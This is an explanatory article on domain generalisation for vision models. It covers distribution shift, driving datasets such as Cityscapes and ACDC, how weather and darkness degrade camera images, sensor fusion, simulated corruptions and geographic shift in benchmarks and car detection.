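# Domain generalisation of vision models across weather, lighting and places

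## What a domain is, and what it means to generalise to a new one

Domain generalisation is the problem of training a machine-learning model to work in conditions missing from its training data. For a vision model, those conditions include the weather, the light, the country and the camera. Much of the research concerns driving, where a model trained on daytime images can end up being used after dark.

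A semantic segmentation model assigns a class such as road, car or person to every pixel of an image. HRNet, one such model, scored 80.4 out of 100 after training on Cityscapes, a set of street images from 50 cities, most of them German, and being tested on the same dataset. Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016, *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*) recorded these images from spring to autumn and deliberately avoided heavy rain and snow. When Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021, *ACDC*) tested the same model on images of Swiss streets at night, it scored 20.6, although the classes were the same and the objects were familiar.

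### Training and testing

A segmentation network turns the pixel values of an image into a score for every class at every pixel, by way of millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, an algorithm compares these scores with labels that people have drawn by hand, computes a loss (a number that grows with the error) and nudges the parameters so that the loss falls. Ordinary training pools all the examples, wherever they come from, and minimises their average loss. The technical name is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, write it for N sources of data, with nᵢ examples (xᵢⱼ, yᵢⱼ) from source i, as the search for the function f that minimises

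(1/N) Σᵢ (1/nᵢ) Σⱼ ℓ(yᵢⱼ, f(xᵢⱼ)),

where ℓ is the loss. This version gives every source equal weight, which comes to the plain average when the sources are equally large. The function f receives the image alone, with no note of its source.

Developers then measure the model on a test set of images kept out of training. Cordts and colleagues divided the 5,000 finely labelled images of Cityscapes into 2,975 for training, 500 for validation (choosing settings during development) and 1,525 for testing, and put all the images from each city in the same set. A good test score is therefore evidence that the model works on new streets, but hardly any evidence that it works at night, because all three sets were recorded in similar conditions.

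Labels of this sort are slow to make, and one Cityscapes image took more than an hour and a half on average. *Playing for Data* (Richter, Vineet and colleagues, 2016) describes the usual way round the shortage. Developers pretrain a network by teaching it to classify whole images, for which millions of labelled examples exist, and then fine-tune it by continuing its training on the smaller segmentation set. The part of the network carried over from pretraining is called the backbone. It turns an image into features, which are internal numbers that stand for edges, textures and parts of objects. Many backbones include batch normalisation, which shifts and rescales each feature by its mean and variance over the current batch of training images. In use, the network normally applies averages stored from training instead, so a model trained on daytime streets rescales the features of a night image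 by daytime values.

### Domains and shifts

A domain is a joint probability distribution P(X, Y) over images X and their labels Y under one set of conditions, such as daytime streets in German cities. Cityscapes is roughly a sample from that domain. The source domain supplies the training data, the target domain is where the model has to work, and any difference between the two distributions is a domain shift.

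The joint distribution factors as P(X)·P(Y|X), which is how often each image occurs times how probable each labelling is for that image. It also factors as P(Y)·P(X|Y). Researchers classify shifts by which factor changes.

Nightfall on a familiar street is a case of covariate shift, in which P(X) changes and P(Y|X) does not. The images are darker, but a person would label any given image the same way whichever domain it came from. Label shift is a change in P(Y), the frequency of the classes. In the pure case, each class still looks the same. The road scenes in *IDD* (Varma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2018), collected in and around Bangalore and Hyderabad, contain a far higher proportion of motorcycles than those in Cityscapes. A model that favours "bicycle" whenever a distant two-wheeler is unclear has the wrong prior for these scenes.

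In concept shift, P(Y|X) itself changes, so the same pixels call for a different label. Flat ground beside Indian roads is a near example. Roads in Cityscapes usually have barriers or pavements beside them, and models trained on it often mark the open ground beside an Indian road as road. Varma and colleagues gave their annotators separate labels for road, flat ground where driving is possible but unsafe, and flat ground that a car cannot use. P(Y|X) depends on both the streets and the labelling rules, and part of the shift here comes from the rules.

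Most real shifts mix covariate shift with other kinds. Even the shift from day to night is pure covariate shift only if X is the whole image. A black patch above the rooftops is probably a tree or a chimney by day and probably sky at night, so a network that relies on local texture would have to label the same patch differently.

These distinctions determine what is achievable. Under covariate shift, a single function from images to labels can in principle be right in every domain, and the difficulty is finding it from limited data. Under concept shift, such a function may not exist. Zhu and colleagues, who call concept shift "posterior drift", compare the best possible classifier that receives only the image with the best possible one that also receives some information about the domain. The difference between their error rates is at most the probability that the two classifiers disagree.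 Zhu and colleagues argue that the usual vision benchmarks are close to the case where the two never disagree and the difference is zero, which would help explain why plain ERM is so hard to beat on them.

### The formal problem

Gilles Blanchard and colleagues first stated the problem formally in a 2011 conference paper, and Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2017) set it out at length in *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning*. In their motivating example, an instrument measures the cells in a patient's blood sample, and a specialist must mark which cells are of a certain type. Each patient's measurements follow a slightly different distribution, so each patient is a domain, and the aim is to label a new patient's cells using labelled data from earlier patients.

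The model has two levels of chance. Above the domains stands a distribution μ whose draws are themselves distributions. One draws N training domains from μ, then labelled examples from each, and the test domain T is one more independent draw from μ. In its simplest form, the quantity to minimise is the expected loss on that new domain:

average over T drawn from μ of [ average over (X, Y) drawn from T of ℓ(f(X), Y) ].

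Sample size therefore means two things, the number of images and the number of domains. Blanchard and colleagues prove that the error of their method approaches the best possible, but only as the number of domains and the number of examples in each both grow without limit. A driving dataset can hold thousands of images but very few domains. The proof also assumes that the new domain is drawn from μ. If μ covers only clear days in German cities, it does not include a Swiss night, so the guarantee does not apply there.

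In this original version, f has a second input, the whole unlabelled test sample, so a prediction about one cell can depend on how the patient's other cells are distributed. Muandet and colleagues, in *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation* (2013), emphasised test data from domains unavailable in training. Zhu and colleagues observe that most later work in vision dropped the test sample and predicts from each image alone. Domain generalisation now usually has this stricter meaning, and the relaxed versions have their own names.

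| Setting | Target data it may use | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Domain generalisation | None | Never |
| Domain adaptation | Usually unlabelled images from one known target domain | During training, before use |
| Test-time adaptation | The unlabelled images that arrive | While the model is in use |
| Plain fine-tuning | Labelled images from the target domain | During training, before use |

*Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (2023) places test-time adaptation between adaptation and generalisation. Adaptation also differs from generalisation in its aim, which is a low error on one fixed domain rather than a low expected error on a domain nobody has picked yet.

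In practice researchers do not always keep to the top row of the table. Schwonberg and Gottschalk (2025), in *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation*, reviewed more than 40 methods that train on synthetic street images and have to work on real ones. Many of these methods also use real photographs from outside the target dataset, for instance to transfer their colours and textures to the synthetic images. Real images were supposed to be the unseen domain, and Schwonberg and Gottschalk object that the practice circumvents the problem and makes methods hard to compare. Pretraining raises a similar doubt, because a huge collection of web images used to train a backbone very likely includes night streets.

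### Accuracy, average precision and mIoU

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of answers that are right. For a segmentation model the answers are pixels, and road, sky and buildings fill most of a street image, so a model can miss every pedestrian and still have a high accuracy. Segmentation researchers therefore prefer intersection over union (IoU), which they compute for each class over the whole test set:

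IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN).

For the class "person", TP is the number of person pixels the model labels correctly, FP is the number of pixels it wrongly labels as person, and FN is the number of person pixels it misses. Mean IoU (mIoU) is the average of the IoU scores for all classes, weighted equally. Papers usually give it out of 100.

Suppose that by day a model labels 900 road pixels correctly, mislabels 50 other pixels as road and misses 50 road pixels. Its road IoU is 900/1,000, or 0.90. For persons it has 30 correct, 10 false and 20 missed pixels, so the IoU is 30/60, or 0.50, and the mIoU of the two classes is 0.70. At night the road counts stay the same, but the person counts change to 10 correct, 10 false and 40 missed. The person IoU drops to 10/60, or about 0.17, and the mIoU to 0.53. Accuracy over the 1,000 pixels that are actually road or person falls only from 93% to 91%.

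Cordts and colleagues point out that large objects still dominate the IoU within each class. One pedestrian near the camera can outweigh several in the distance, so they added a variant of IoU that corrects for each object's size.

Object detectors draw boxes around objects instead of labelling pixels, and give each box a confidence score. A box is correct if it overlaps a real object of the right class closely enough. Precision is the share of boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Accepting less confident boxes raises recall but usually lowers precision. Average precision (AP) summarises this trade-off by averaging precision over the levels of recall, and benchmarks then average AP over the classes.

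### Where one domain ends and the next begins

The definition refers to one set of conditions but doesn't specify how narrow that set must be. Images of a lit shopping street, an unlit country road and a motorway in the last minutes of dusk have different distributions, so on a strict reading "night" is many domains. The finely labelled part of Cityscapes contains 27 domains if each city counts as one, but a single domain if clear daytime in central Europe counts as one.

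Sakaridis and colleagues had to define each domain in ACDC, their set of 4,006 Swiss images of fog, night, rain and snow. They allowed only one adverse condition per recording, so the set has no rainy nights, and they kept only the stretches where the condition was intense. They mounted the camera in front of the windscreen at night and in normal conditions, and behind it in fog, rain and snow. In ACDC, the domain "rain" therefore means heavy rain by day, seen through a windscreen.

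One definition of normal conditions is daytime with good visibility, no precipitation and no snow on the ground. Under this definition, a street where rain has just stopped is normal, however strongly the wet asphalt reflects the sky, but a street where snow has just stopped is not, because snow still covers the ground. Nothing about cameras or networks requires treating the two differently.

Cityscapes is not a completely uniform domain. Cordts and colleagues trained a network on the 500 validation images and tested it on parts of the test set. Scores differed by less than 1.5 points across city sizes and locations. But the network scored 3.8 points better on images from the end of the year than on the whole test set, and 4.5 points better on images from cold days. They attributed this to the softer light of cloudy autumn skies. Training for cold or warm days improved results on the matching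 test images but not on the balanced set.

How much a detector loses on a new domain depends on where the boundary between domains is drawn. In *BDD100K*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2018) divided one collection of American driving images in two ways, first by time of day and then into city streets and everything else, and trained the same detector on 30,000 images each time. On images from other hours, the detector trained only on daytime images reached an AP of 23.6, which was 2.4 points below the 26.0 it reached after training on a random mix. On non-city images, the city-trained detector reached 26.5, almost the same as the 26.6 from a random mix. Yu and colleagues call the city discrepancy significant too, because the city-trained detector did 3 points worse outside the city than in it. But the detector trained on the random mix also did about 2 points worse there, which suggests that most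 of the drop comes from non-city images being harder.

Where the boundaries between domains are drawn can also change whether a method appears to help. Sakaridis and colleagues used BDL, a domain adaptation method, to fit a Cityscapes model to ACDC. When they treated all four conditions as a single target, the model scored an mIoU of 37.7, against 38.0 with no adaptation. When they treated each condition as a separate target, BDL raised mIoU by about 4 points in fog, 4 at night and 5 in rain, but lowered it by about 4 in snow.

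### The main driving datasets

In published experiments, a domain is often simply a dataset, with its own place, weather, camera and labelling rules. In *The SYNTHIA Dataset*, Ros, Sellart and colleagues (2016) rendered images from a virtual city, and they note that even two real cameras can differ enough to require adaptation. When a model scores lower on another dataset, the country or the weather is only one possible cause.

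| Dataset | Place | Conditions | Size | Real or synthetic | Described by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cityscapes | 50 cities, mostly German | Daytime, spring to autumn, no heavy rain or snow | 5,000 finely and 20,000 coarsely labelled images | Real | Cordts and colleagues |
| BDD100K | United States, including New York and the San Francisco Bay Area | Day and night about equally; varied weather | 100,000 videos; 10,000 pixel-labelled images | Real | Yu and colleagues |
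| Mapillary Vistas | Many locations, from users' uploads | Mostly clear daytime; many kinds of camera | 25,000 images | Real | Varma and colleagues |
| IDD | Bangalore, Hyderabad and their outskirts | Dawn to dusk; heavy shadow, dust, smog | 10,004 images | Real | Varma and colleagues |
| ACDC | Switzerland | Fog, night, rain, snow | 4,006 images, each with a clear daytime counterpart | Real | Sakaridis and colleagues |
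| GTA5 | The game Grand Theft Auto V | Whatever occurred during play | 24,966 images | Synthetic | Richter and colleagues |
| SYNTHIA | A virtual city | Four seasons; sun, cloud, dusk, winter snow | 13,400 single images; about 200,000 video frames | Synthetic | Ros and colleagues |

Synthetic sets are popular as source domains because they take less work to label than real images. Richter and colleagues labelled their game images in 49 hours, because the game reuses surfaces from frame to frame and a label given once carries over. They estimated that the methods used for real images would have taken at least 12 person-years. Even a large real set can have few suitable images for a given task. About half of the BDD100K videos were filmed at night, but Sakaridis and colleagues counted only 345 night images among the 10,000 with pixel labels, and they considered the labels on its adverse-condition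 images unreliable.

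## What fog, rain, snow and darkness do to camera images

Bad weather and darkness can remove information from an image, so that no amount of training would let a model recover it from that image, or leave the information there in a form unfamiliar to the model. A pedestrian's outline is lost if their coat differs from the dark wall behind by less than the sensor's noise. A pavement under fresh snow can usually still be located from house fronts and parked cars, but Cityscapes contains hardly any white pavements to learn from. More varied training images can help only with unfamiliarity, while lost information has to come from another moment or another sensor.

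### Fog

Fog droplets deflect some of the light on its way from an object to the camera, and they also deflect daylight from elsewhere into the same path. For a pixel that shows a surface at distance d, the usual model is

I = J·t + A(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd).

Here J is the brightness the pixel would have in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog, and I is the brightness the camera records. The transmission t is the fraction of the surface's light that reaches the camera, and β grows with the density of the fog.

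Two surfaces at the same distance share the term A(1 − t), so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other, and fog multiplies their contrast by t. Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which t falls to 5%. Since exp(−3) is about 0.05, visibility is about 3/β, and fog with β = 0.03 per metre gives a visibility of 100 m. In this fog, a car keeps exp(−1.5), or 22%, of its contrast with the road beside it at 50 m, and 5% at 100 m.

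If the car and the road differ by 100 of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image in clear air, the fog reduces the difference to 22 levels at 50 m and 5 levels at 100 m. At 200 m the difference is a quarter of one level, and rounding can erase it. Software can restore the original contrast by subtracting the fog's light and dividing by t. But the division also multiplies the sensor's noise, by a factor of 20 at 100 m, so the car is no easier to distinguish from the noise. Removing haze this way can make an image more like those a model was trained on, but it cannot recover detail that the fog has erased.

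The formula assumes uniform fog under daylight. At night, headlights and street lamps light the fog from inside, so A varies across the image. Repeated scattering also creates a halo around each lamp.

### Darkness and glare

Light reaches a sensor as separate photons, at random moments. A pixel that collects N photons on average will vary by about √N from one exposure to the next, so its signal-to-noise ratio is N/√N, or √N. With 10,000 photons the ratio is 100, and with 100 photons it is 10. A lit street at night can easily be a thousand times darker than the same street on an overcast day.

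Cameras compensate for low light in two ways. Raising the gain brightens the picture but adds little information, because it amplifies the photon noise as much as the signal. A longer exposure collects more photons but increases motion blur. A car at 50 km/h moves 1.4 cm during an exposure of 1/1000 of a second and 46 cm during an exposure of 1/30 of a second.

Night also changes how things look even when they remain visible. The sky turns from the brightest part of the image to one of the darkest, and a car may appear as little more than two red lights.

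Glare from a headlight or a low sun can push pixels to their maximum value, which erases any detail in that part of the scene. Some of the light also scatters inside the lens and windscreen and spreads over neighbouring pixels, lowering contrast much as fog does. A low sun is common on clear days, so a test set sorted by weather would count images with sun glare as normal.

### Rain and snow

A falling raindrop moves far enough during one exposure to appear as a streak. Streaks near the camera briefly hide small areas, while the many distant ones merge into a fog-like veil. Drops on the lens or windscreen stay longer, and each acts as a small lens that shows a distorted view of another part of the scene. Wet asphalt reflects lamps and buildings, which puts bright vertical shapes on a surface that is plain grey in most training images.

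Rain's effect on camera images depends on its intensity. Yang, Zhang and Wang, in *ERF*, filmed more than 30 drives in Singapore and compared them with readings from the nearest weather stations. They kept four in which rain fell at 57 to 76 mm an hour, which the World Meteorological Organization classes as "violent" because it exceeds 50 mm. In heavy rain, drops on the windscreen had clear edges, and SAM, a general model for outlining objects, could pick them out. In violent rain, the drops joined into sheets of running water of uneven thickness, which SAM did not detect. Wipers removed the sheet but left a thin film that blurred the view until new drops landed.

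Yang and colleagues' Extreme RainFall dataset has 100 labelled frames, on which the best of 12 image-based methods reached an mIoU of 62.4. In one frame, running water smeared a car so badly that three leading models labelled it as fence, road and wall. The frame itself seems to have lost the information needed to identify the car. Human annotators also had trouble with single frames and consulted the frames before and after, so a video can contain information that a single image lacks. The three video models tested did much worse, with 36.5 at best, but they were trained on a different source dataset and used an older, lighter network, so their scores are poor evidence about the value of video. The researchers also didn't test the models on the same streets in dry weather, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall comes from the rain and how much from Singapore or the camera.

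Falling snowflakes affect images rather like rain streaks, but they are slower and more opaque. Snow on the ground changes the street as well as the image. Where it covers a kerb or lane marking, even a perfect camera would record only snow. The right driving behaviour may also change, since drivers often follow the tracks of earlier cars instead of the hidden lanes. A model can still infer where the road ends from objects that stick out of the snow, but it needs training examples to learn how.

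### What retraining recovers

The ACDC dataset offers a rough way to separate the effect of conditions unfamiliar to a model from the effect of information lost from the image. Sakaridis and colleagues drove each route twice, once in fog, rain, snow or darkness and once on a clear day. An algorithm matched the GPS readings of the two drives in order, so each adverse-condition image is paired with a clear-day image from roughly the same viewpoint.

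Annotators labelled every adverse image in two stages. They first worked from the image alone and left blank any pixel whose class was in doubt. They then filled in what they could and corrected mistakes, using the video around the adverse image and a paired image of the same place in clear conditions. The paired image helped with buildings and kerbs, and the video with people and cars, which were rarely in the same place on both drives. The work took 3.3 hours per image on average. About 85% of all pixels kept their first-stage label, 7.5% got their final label only in the second stage, and 7.5% remained unlabelled. Annotators therefore could not reliably tell the class of about 15% of pixels from the adverse image alone.

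Sakaridis and colleagues then tested several networks after training them on Cityscapes, and again after training them on 1,600 labelled ACDC images covering all four conditions. The mIoU scores below are for ACDC's 2,000 test images.

| Network | Training data | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RefineNet | Cityscapes | 46.4 | 29.0 | 52.6 | 43.3 | 43.7 |
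| RefineNet | ACDC | 65.7 | 55.5 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 65.3 |
| DeepLabv3+ | Cityscapes | 45.7 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 41.6 |
| DeepLabv3+ | ACDC | 69.1 | 60.9 | 74.1 | 69.6 | 70.0 |
| HRNet | Cityscapes | 38.4 | 20.6 | 44.8 | 35.1 | 35.3 |
| HRNet | ACDC | 74.7 | 65.3 | 77.7 | 76.3 | 75.0 |

HRNet scored 80.4 on Cityscapes itself but 45 points lower on ACDC. Training on ACDC recovered 40 of those points, which suggests that most of the loss came from unfamiliarity and at most a small part from missing information. The remaining gap is larger at night, where HRNet stayed 15 points below its Cityscapes score even after training.

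The scores for individual classes fit this interpretation. DeepLabv2, an older network, had an IoU of 2.9 for sky at night after training on Cityscapes and 75.3 after training on ACDC's night images, so the sky was recognisable in the dark. Training on snowy images raised DeepLabv3+'s IoU in snow from 33 to 71 for pavements and from 4 to 47 for terrain, the class for grass and soil. In fog, however, the same network reached only 54 for persons and 40 for bicycles even after training on fog, compared with 71 and 66 when trained and tested on rain. Sakaridis and colleagues attribute this to distant people and bicycles, which are small in the image and have little contrast left.

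But the difference between the two scores is a rough measure that can be too high or too low. ACDC's training and test images come from the same camera, a GoPro, so some of the 40 points may come from the network adapting to the camera. A result from another experiment may be a sign of this. DeepLabv3+ trained only on fog images, all taken by day, scored 40.7 at night, far above the 25.0 of the version trained on Cityscapes. Either training on fog helps with darkness or the network had adapted to the dataset. Scores on ACDC's clear-weather images would help to distinguish these explanations, but the 2021 experiments did not include any.

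The calculation also leaves out some lost information, because pixels that stayed unlabelled do not count towards the score. A network can also label an invisible surface correctly from its surroundings, for instance by labelling a black strip between a road and a house as pavement. This helps with mapping a street but not with detecting a person standing on the strip. The five remaining points are not necessarily lost information either, because ACDC's training set is little more than half the size of the Cityscapes one and its scenes may be harder.

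Night images seem to be more useful for training than images of the other conditions. DeepLabv3+ scored 58.5 in fog when trained only on night images, but 40.7 at night when trained on fog images. Sakaridis and colleagues also found that, for every network they examined, one model trained on all conditions did better over the whole test set than four specialists, each applied to its own condition. HRNet trained on Cityscapes and ACDC together scored 81.2 on Cityscapes and 74.8 on ACDC, so training on bad weather as well did not reduce its accuracy on clear days.

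### How far the gap has closed

How much of the loss comes from unfamiliar conditions depends heavily on the network. *MUSES* (Brödermann, Bruggemann and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with a later architecture, Mask2Former, and a large backbone. Training on Cityscapes gave 65.7 on the ACDC test set, and training on ACDC gave 76.3. The gap was about 11 points, compared with 40 for HRNet, almost entirely because the Cityscapes-trained model had improved.

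Vision foundation models, backbones pretrained on very large collections of images, have narrowed the gap further. In *Causal-Tune*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared methods trained on Cityscapes without any ACDC images. Their own method scored 81.3 in fog, 75.4 in snow, 75.2 in rain and 56.2 at night. Rein, the method that reached 62.4 in Singapore's violent rain, scored 72.5 in ACDC's rain. *Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation* (2026) reports the best results found for fog and night, 83.7 and 57.9. Its score in snow, 75.3, is almost the same as Zhang and colleagues' 75.4.

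These figures are not strictly comparable with those of 2021, because Zhang and colleagues used ACDC's 406 validation images instead of its test set. But in fog, a model trained without ACDC's foggy images now does about as well as models do on clear streets, which suggests that the foggy images still contained most of the information that older networks failed to use. At night, scores have more than doubled since the early domain generalisation methods, which reached 21 to 24, but remain more than 20 points below those in fog.

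Methods that are also allowed to use unlabelled ACDC images do better overall. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ICM*, report 75.7 across the four conditions with the DINOv3 backbone, about the same as HRNet scored in 2021 with full labels. They note that earlier adaptation methods fail on snow-covered pavements and confuse sky, vegetation and buildings on dark nights. They also note that stronger backbones have not closed the gap to fully supervised training.

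The supplement to *Continual Adaptation of Vision Foundational Models for Semantic Segmentation in Adverse Weather*, by Jangamreddy, Baktashmotlagh and Arora, reports an even higher figure, 77.9, for a model that keeps adapting during use. This figure deserves some caution because another table in the same supplement gives 74.2 for what appears to be the same model. The unadapted DINOv2 baseline is another reason for caution, since it scores 69.5 at night, while Zhang and colleagues list 55.9 for Rein, which is built on DINOv2.

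### What other sensors add

A different sensor may still capture information that never reached the camera. Lidar measures distance by timing the reflections of its own laser pulses, so it works in complete darkness. Radar does the same with radio waves, which pass through fog and rain with little loss because their wavelength is much longer than the droplets are wide. An event camera records changes in brightness at each pixel separately, so it can handle very bright and very dark areas at once.

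Brödermann and colleagues mounted all three beside an ordinary camera and labelled 2,500 images from Switzerland, including fog, rain and snow at night. Their annotators also worked in two stages. In the first they used only the camera image, and in the second they could also consult the lidar and event recordings and a clear image of the same place. The final labels contain about one and a half times as many separate objects as the first-stage labels. A camera-only model scored 58.0 against the first-stage labels and 46.9 against the final ones. Much of that difference must come from objects and surfaces that people could not make out in the camera image.

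Brödermann and colleagues trained versions of Mask2Former with different sensors and compared their panoptic quality (PQ) in each condition. PQ is scored out of 100 and also requires the model to separate neighbouring objects of the same class.

| Input | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Day | Night |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Camera only | 48.8 | 46.5 | 45.4 | 42.2 | 49.4 | 39.4 |
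| Camera and event camera | 52.1 | 49.4 | 48.2 | 42.6 | 51.7 | 42.2 |
| Camera and radar | 52.9 | 49.5 | 49.9 | 46.1 | 52.9 | 44.8 |
| Camera and lidar | 54.2 | 49.9 | 52.2 | 47.6 | 53.7 | 48.0 |
| All four | 55.3 | 50.3 | 53.8 | 47.9 | 54.1 | 49.7 |

The extra sensors help most at night, by 10.3 points, and least in fog, by 3.8. They also add 6.5 points in clear weather, so part of the gain comes from better depth information, which would help in any conditions.

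The gain in fog is small because a lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, so its strength falls with exp(−2βd). In the fog of the earlier example, a car 50 m away returns 5% of the light it would return in clear air, and droplets close to the sensor also reflect light back. In the foggy recordings, 22.3% of the labelled objects produced no lidar returns, and 43.4% produced fewer than ten. Radar penetrates fog, but its resolution is coarse. The radar on this car had an angular resolution of 0.9 degrees, or almost 80 cm at 50 m, and no radar can detect the colour of a traffic light.

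The dataset also mostly avoids the problem of dirt and water on the sensors, because Brödermann and colleagues put a water-repellent coating on the lidar's cover and on the window in front of the cameras, and wiped both regularly. A car in ordinary use might not get such care.

### Simulated weather

Images of real bad weather are hard to collect, so researchers often simulate it. Fog is easy to add with the fog formula if the distance to the scene at every pixel is known. For Foggy Cityscapes (2018), Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool estimated distances from the stereo camera used for Cityscapes, filled the gaps and applied the formula with a fixed β. The original labels remain valid, so the foggy images are useful as training data. But the original photos were taken in clear weather, so shadows can be too sharp for fog, the road is dry, and most cars have their lights off. Errors in the estimated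 distances also put the wrong amount of fog around the edges of objects.

Sakaridis and colleagues tested several models on ACDC's images of real fog. A model trained on Foggy Cityscapes scored 45.6, while RefineNet trained on the original clear images scored slightly higher, at 46.4. A third model, trained on a refined version of the simulated fog and on real foggy images from Zurich, scored 51.2. These results are weak evidence against simulated fog itself, because the training methods also differed.

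ImageNet-C is the best-known set of simulated corruptions for image classification. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich made it in 2019 by applying 15 corruptions, each at five levels of severity, to the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as heavy JPEG compression. One of the noise corruptions imitates low light by drawing each pixel from a Poisson distribution, the distribution that photon counts follow.

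The weather corruptions are cruder. For fog, the program adds a random cloudy pattern to the photograph and rescales the brightness. Real fog thickens with distance, but ImageNet doesn't record how far away things are, so the pattern can cover a dog in the foreground as thickly as the hills behind it. For snow, the program scatters random bright specks, smears them in one direction and whitens the picture, but it doesn't add snow to the ground. For frost, it lays a photograph of ice crystals over the image. The 15 corruptions don't include rain or night, and the one called "brightness" makes pictures lighter.

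ImageNet-C is covariate shift by construction, because the pixels change while the scene and the label stay the same. Each corrupted photograph has an exact clean original, so any drop in accuracy comes from the corruption. Outdoor recordings cannot match this control, because the street, camera or traffic may also change between them. But because the scene stays the same, ImageNet-C leaves out effects such as snow-covered kerbs, wet reflections and lit headlamps, and separate experiments are needed to test whether robustness to it carries over to real weather.

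## What changes from one place to another

A sharp photograph taken at midday can still be hard for a model if it comes from a country missing from the training data. Unlike fog or darkness, a change of country alters the street itself. Its buildings and vehicles look different, come in a different mix of types, and have different surroundings. Sometimes the correct label changes too. A more sensitive camera helps little, because the image already contains the information.

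### Context, design and frequency

Kalluri, Xu and Chandraker (2023), in *GeoNet*, describe these differences by dividing an image x into its foreground f, the main objects, and its background b. For a class y, they write the joint distribution as

P(x, y) = P(b|y) · P(f|y) · P(y).

For the class "living room", the sofa and table are foreground, and the walls and floor are background. Context shift is a change in P(b|y), the distribution of backgrounds within a class. Design shift is a change in P(f|y), the distribution of foregrounds within a class. Prior shift, also called label shift, is a change in P(y), the distribution of the classes themselves. Separating P(b|y) from P(f|y) assumes that foreground and background are independent once the class is known. This is only roughly true, since a wood-burning stove, for example, is more likely than an electric one to stand outdoors.

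Kalluri and colleagues collected Flickr photographs with GPS positions in the United States and Asia. They used them to build two benchmarks, GeoPlaces, which covers 205 kinds of scene, and GeoImNet, which covers 600 kinds of object. They trained ResNet-50, a common mid-sized network, on one region at a time and measured its accuracy on both regions.

| Benchmark | Trained on | Tested on USA | Tested on Asia |
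| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GeoPlaces | USA | 56.4 | 36.3 |
| GeoPlaces | Asia | 21.0 | 49.6 |
| GeoImNet | USA | 56.4 | 37.0 |
| GeoImNet | Asia | 40.4 | 60.4 |

The American-trained network lost 20 points on Asian scenes and 19 on Asian objects. As with the BDD100K detectors, comparing two networks on the same images is safer. On Asian images, the American-trained network was 23 points behind the Asian-trained one for objects and 13 points behind for scenes. The scene gap is probably an underestimate, because the Asian training labels for scenes came from users' tags and contain more errors than the American ones.

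Category frequencies differ a great deal between the regions. When Kalluri and colleagues listed the 200 ImageNet categories with the most images in each region, only 62 categories were on both lists. Baseball stadiums are more common in the American photographs, and monasteries and outdoor markets in the Asian ones. To remove this prior shift, they cut every category to between 200 and 300 images and dropped categories that were too small. The loss from the United States to Asia shrank from 20.1 to 12.9 points for scenes and from 19.4 to 15.4 for objects. Differences in frequency therefore seem to explain about a third of the loss for scenes and a fifth for objects, although the balanced sets also had fewer images and categories.

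The rest of the accuracy loss must come from context, design or labelling. Accuracy fell least for food such as bottled water, which looks much the same everywhere. It fell more for animals, even though a species looks similar on both continents, and Kalluri and colleagues attribute this to different habitats and weather. Candles, brooms and sewing machines vary in design. The American-trained network labelled an Asian kitchen "art studio", relying on the background. It also labelled an oil lamp "bouquet", although it relied on the correct part of the image.

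Kalluri and colleagues also tried eight domain adaptation methods that use unlabelled images from the target region. All eight scored lower than the unadapted network on both benchmarks and in both directions of transfer. Several of these methods work well on benchmarks where the domains differ mainly in style, such as photographs and drawings.

### The size of a car

Design shift can be a simple difference in length. In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained car detectors on five driving datasets and tested each on all five. KITTI comes from in and around Karlsruhe, Argoverse from Miami and Pittsburgh, nuScenes from Boston and Singapore, Lyft from Palo Alto, and Waymo from Phoenix, Mountain View and San Francisco. The detectors used only lidar, so colours, shadows and image style cannot explain the results.

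Each detector had to draw a three-dimensional box around every car. A box counted as correct if its volumetric IoU with the true box was above 0.7. The table gives average precision for unobstructed cars within 30 m.

| Tested on | Trained on KITTI | Trained on KITTI, box sizes corrected | Trained on the same dataset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Argoverse | 27.7 | 65.7 | 57.8 |
| nuScenes | 13.3 | 33.5 | 38.1 |
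| Lyft | 51.8 | 74.8 | 87.3 |
| Waymo | 11.9 | 77.1 | 85.3 |

For the middle column of scores, Wang and colleagues gave every detected car its true length, width and height but left its position and direction alone. On Waymo, this raised the score from 11.9 to 77.1. The KITTI detector had found most of the American cars, but its boxes were too small. (On Argoverse the corrected score is even higher than that of the home-trained detector, which makes size errors of its own.)

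The average car in KITTI is 3.89 m long, 1.62 m wide and 1.53 m high, while the average in Waymo is 4.80 m, 2.11 m and 1.79 m. Suppose a detector centres a box of 3.9 × 1.6 × 1.5 m on a car that measures 4.8 × 2.1 × 1.8 m. The box lies inside the car's true box, so the IoU is the ratio of their volumes, 9.4/18.1, or 0.52. The detection counts as a miss even though its position is perfect. Lidar usually records only the sides of a car that face the sensor, so the network has to estimate the rest from the cars in its training data.

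This error matters more for some uses of the box than for others. When Wang and colleagues lowered the IoU threshold below 0.4, detectors trained on the other datasets did about as well on KITTI as those trained on KITTI itself. They would be good enough to detect that a car is ahead. But in the example, the car extends 45 cm beyond the box at each end, which matters when another vehicle has to pass close to it.

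Wang and colleagues stretched the cars in the KITTI training scans, along with their boxes, by the difference in average size, and then continued training. This raised the score on Waymo to 53.3 without any labelled Waymo scans. Using average sizes from national car sales instead worked slightly less well. Fine-tuning on ten labelled Waymo scenes raised the score further, to 70.9. All these methods use some information about the target, so they are forms of adaptation.

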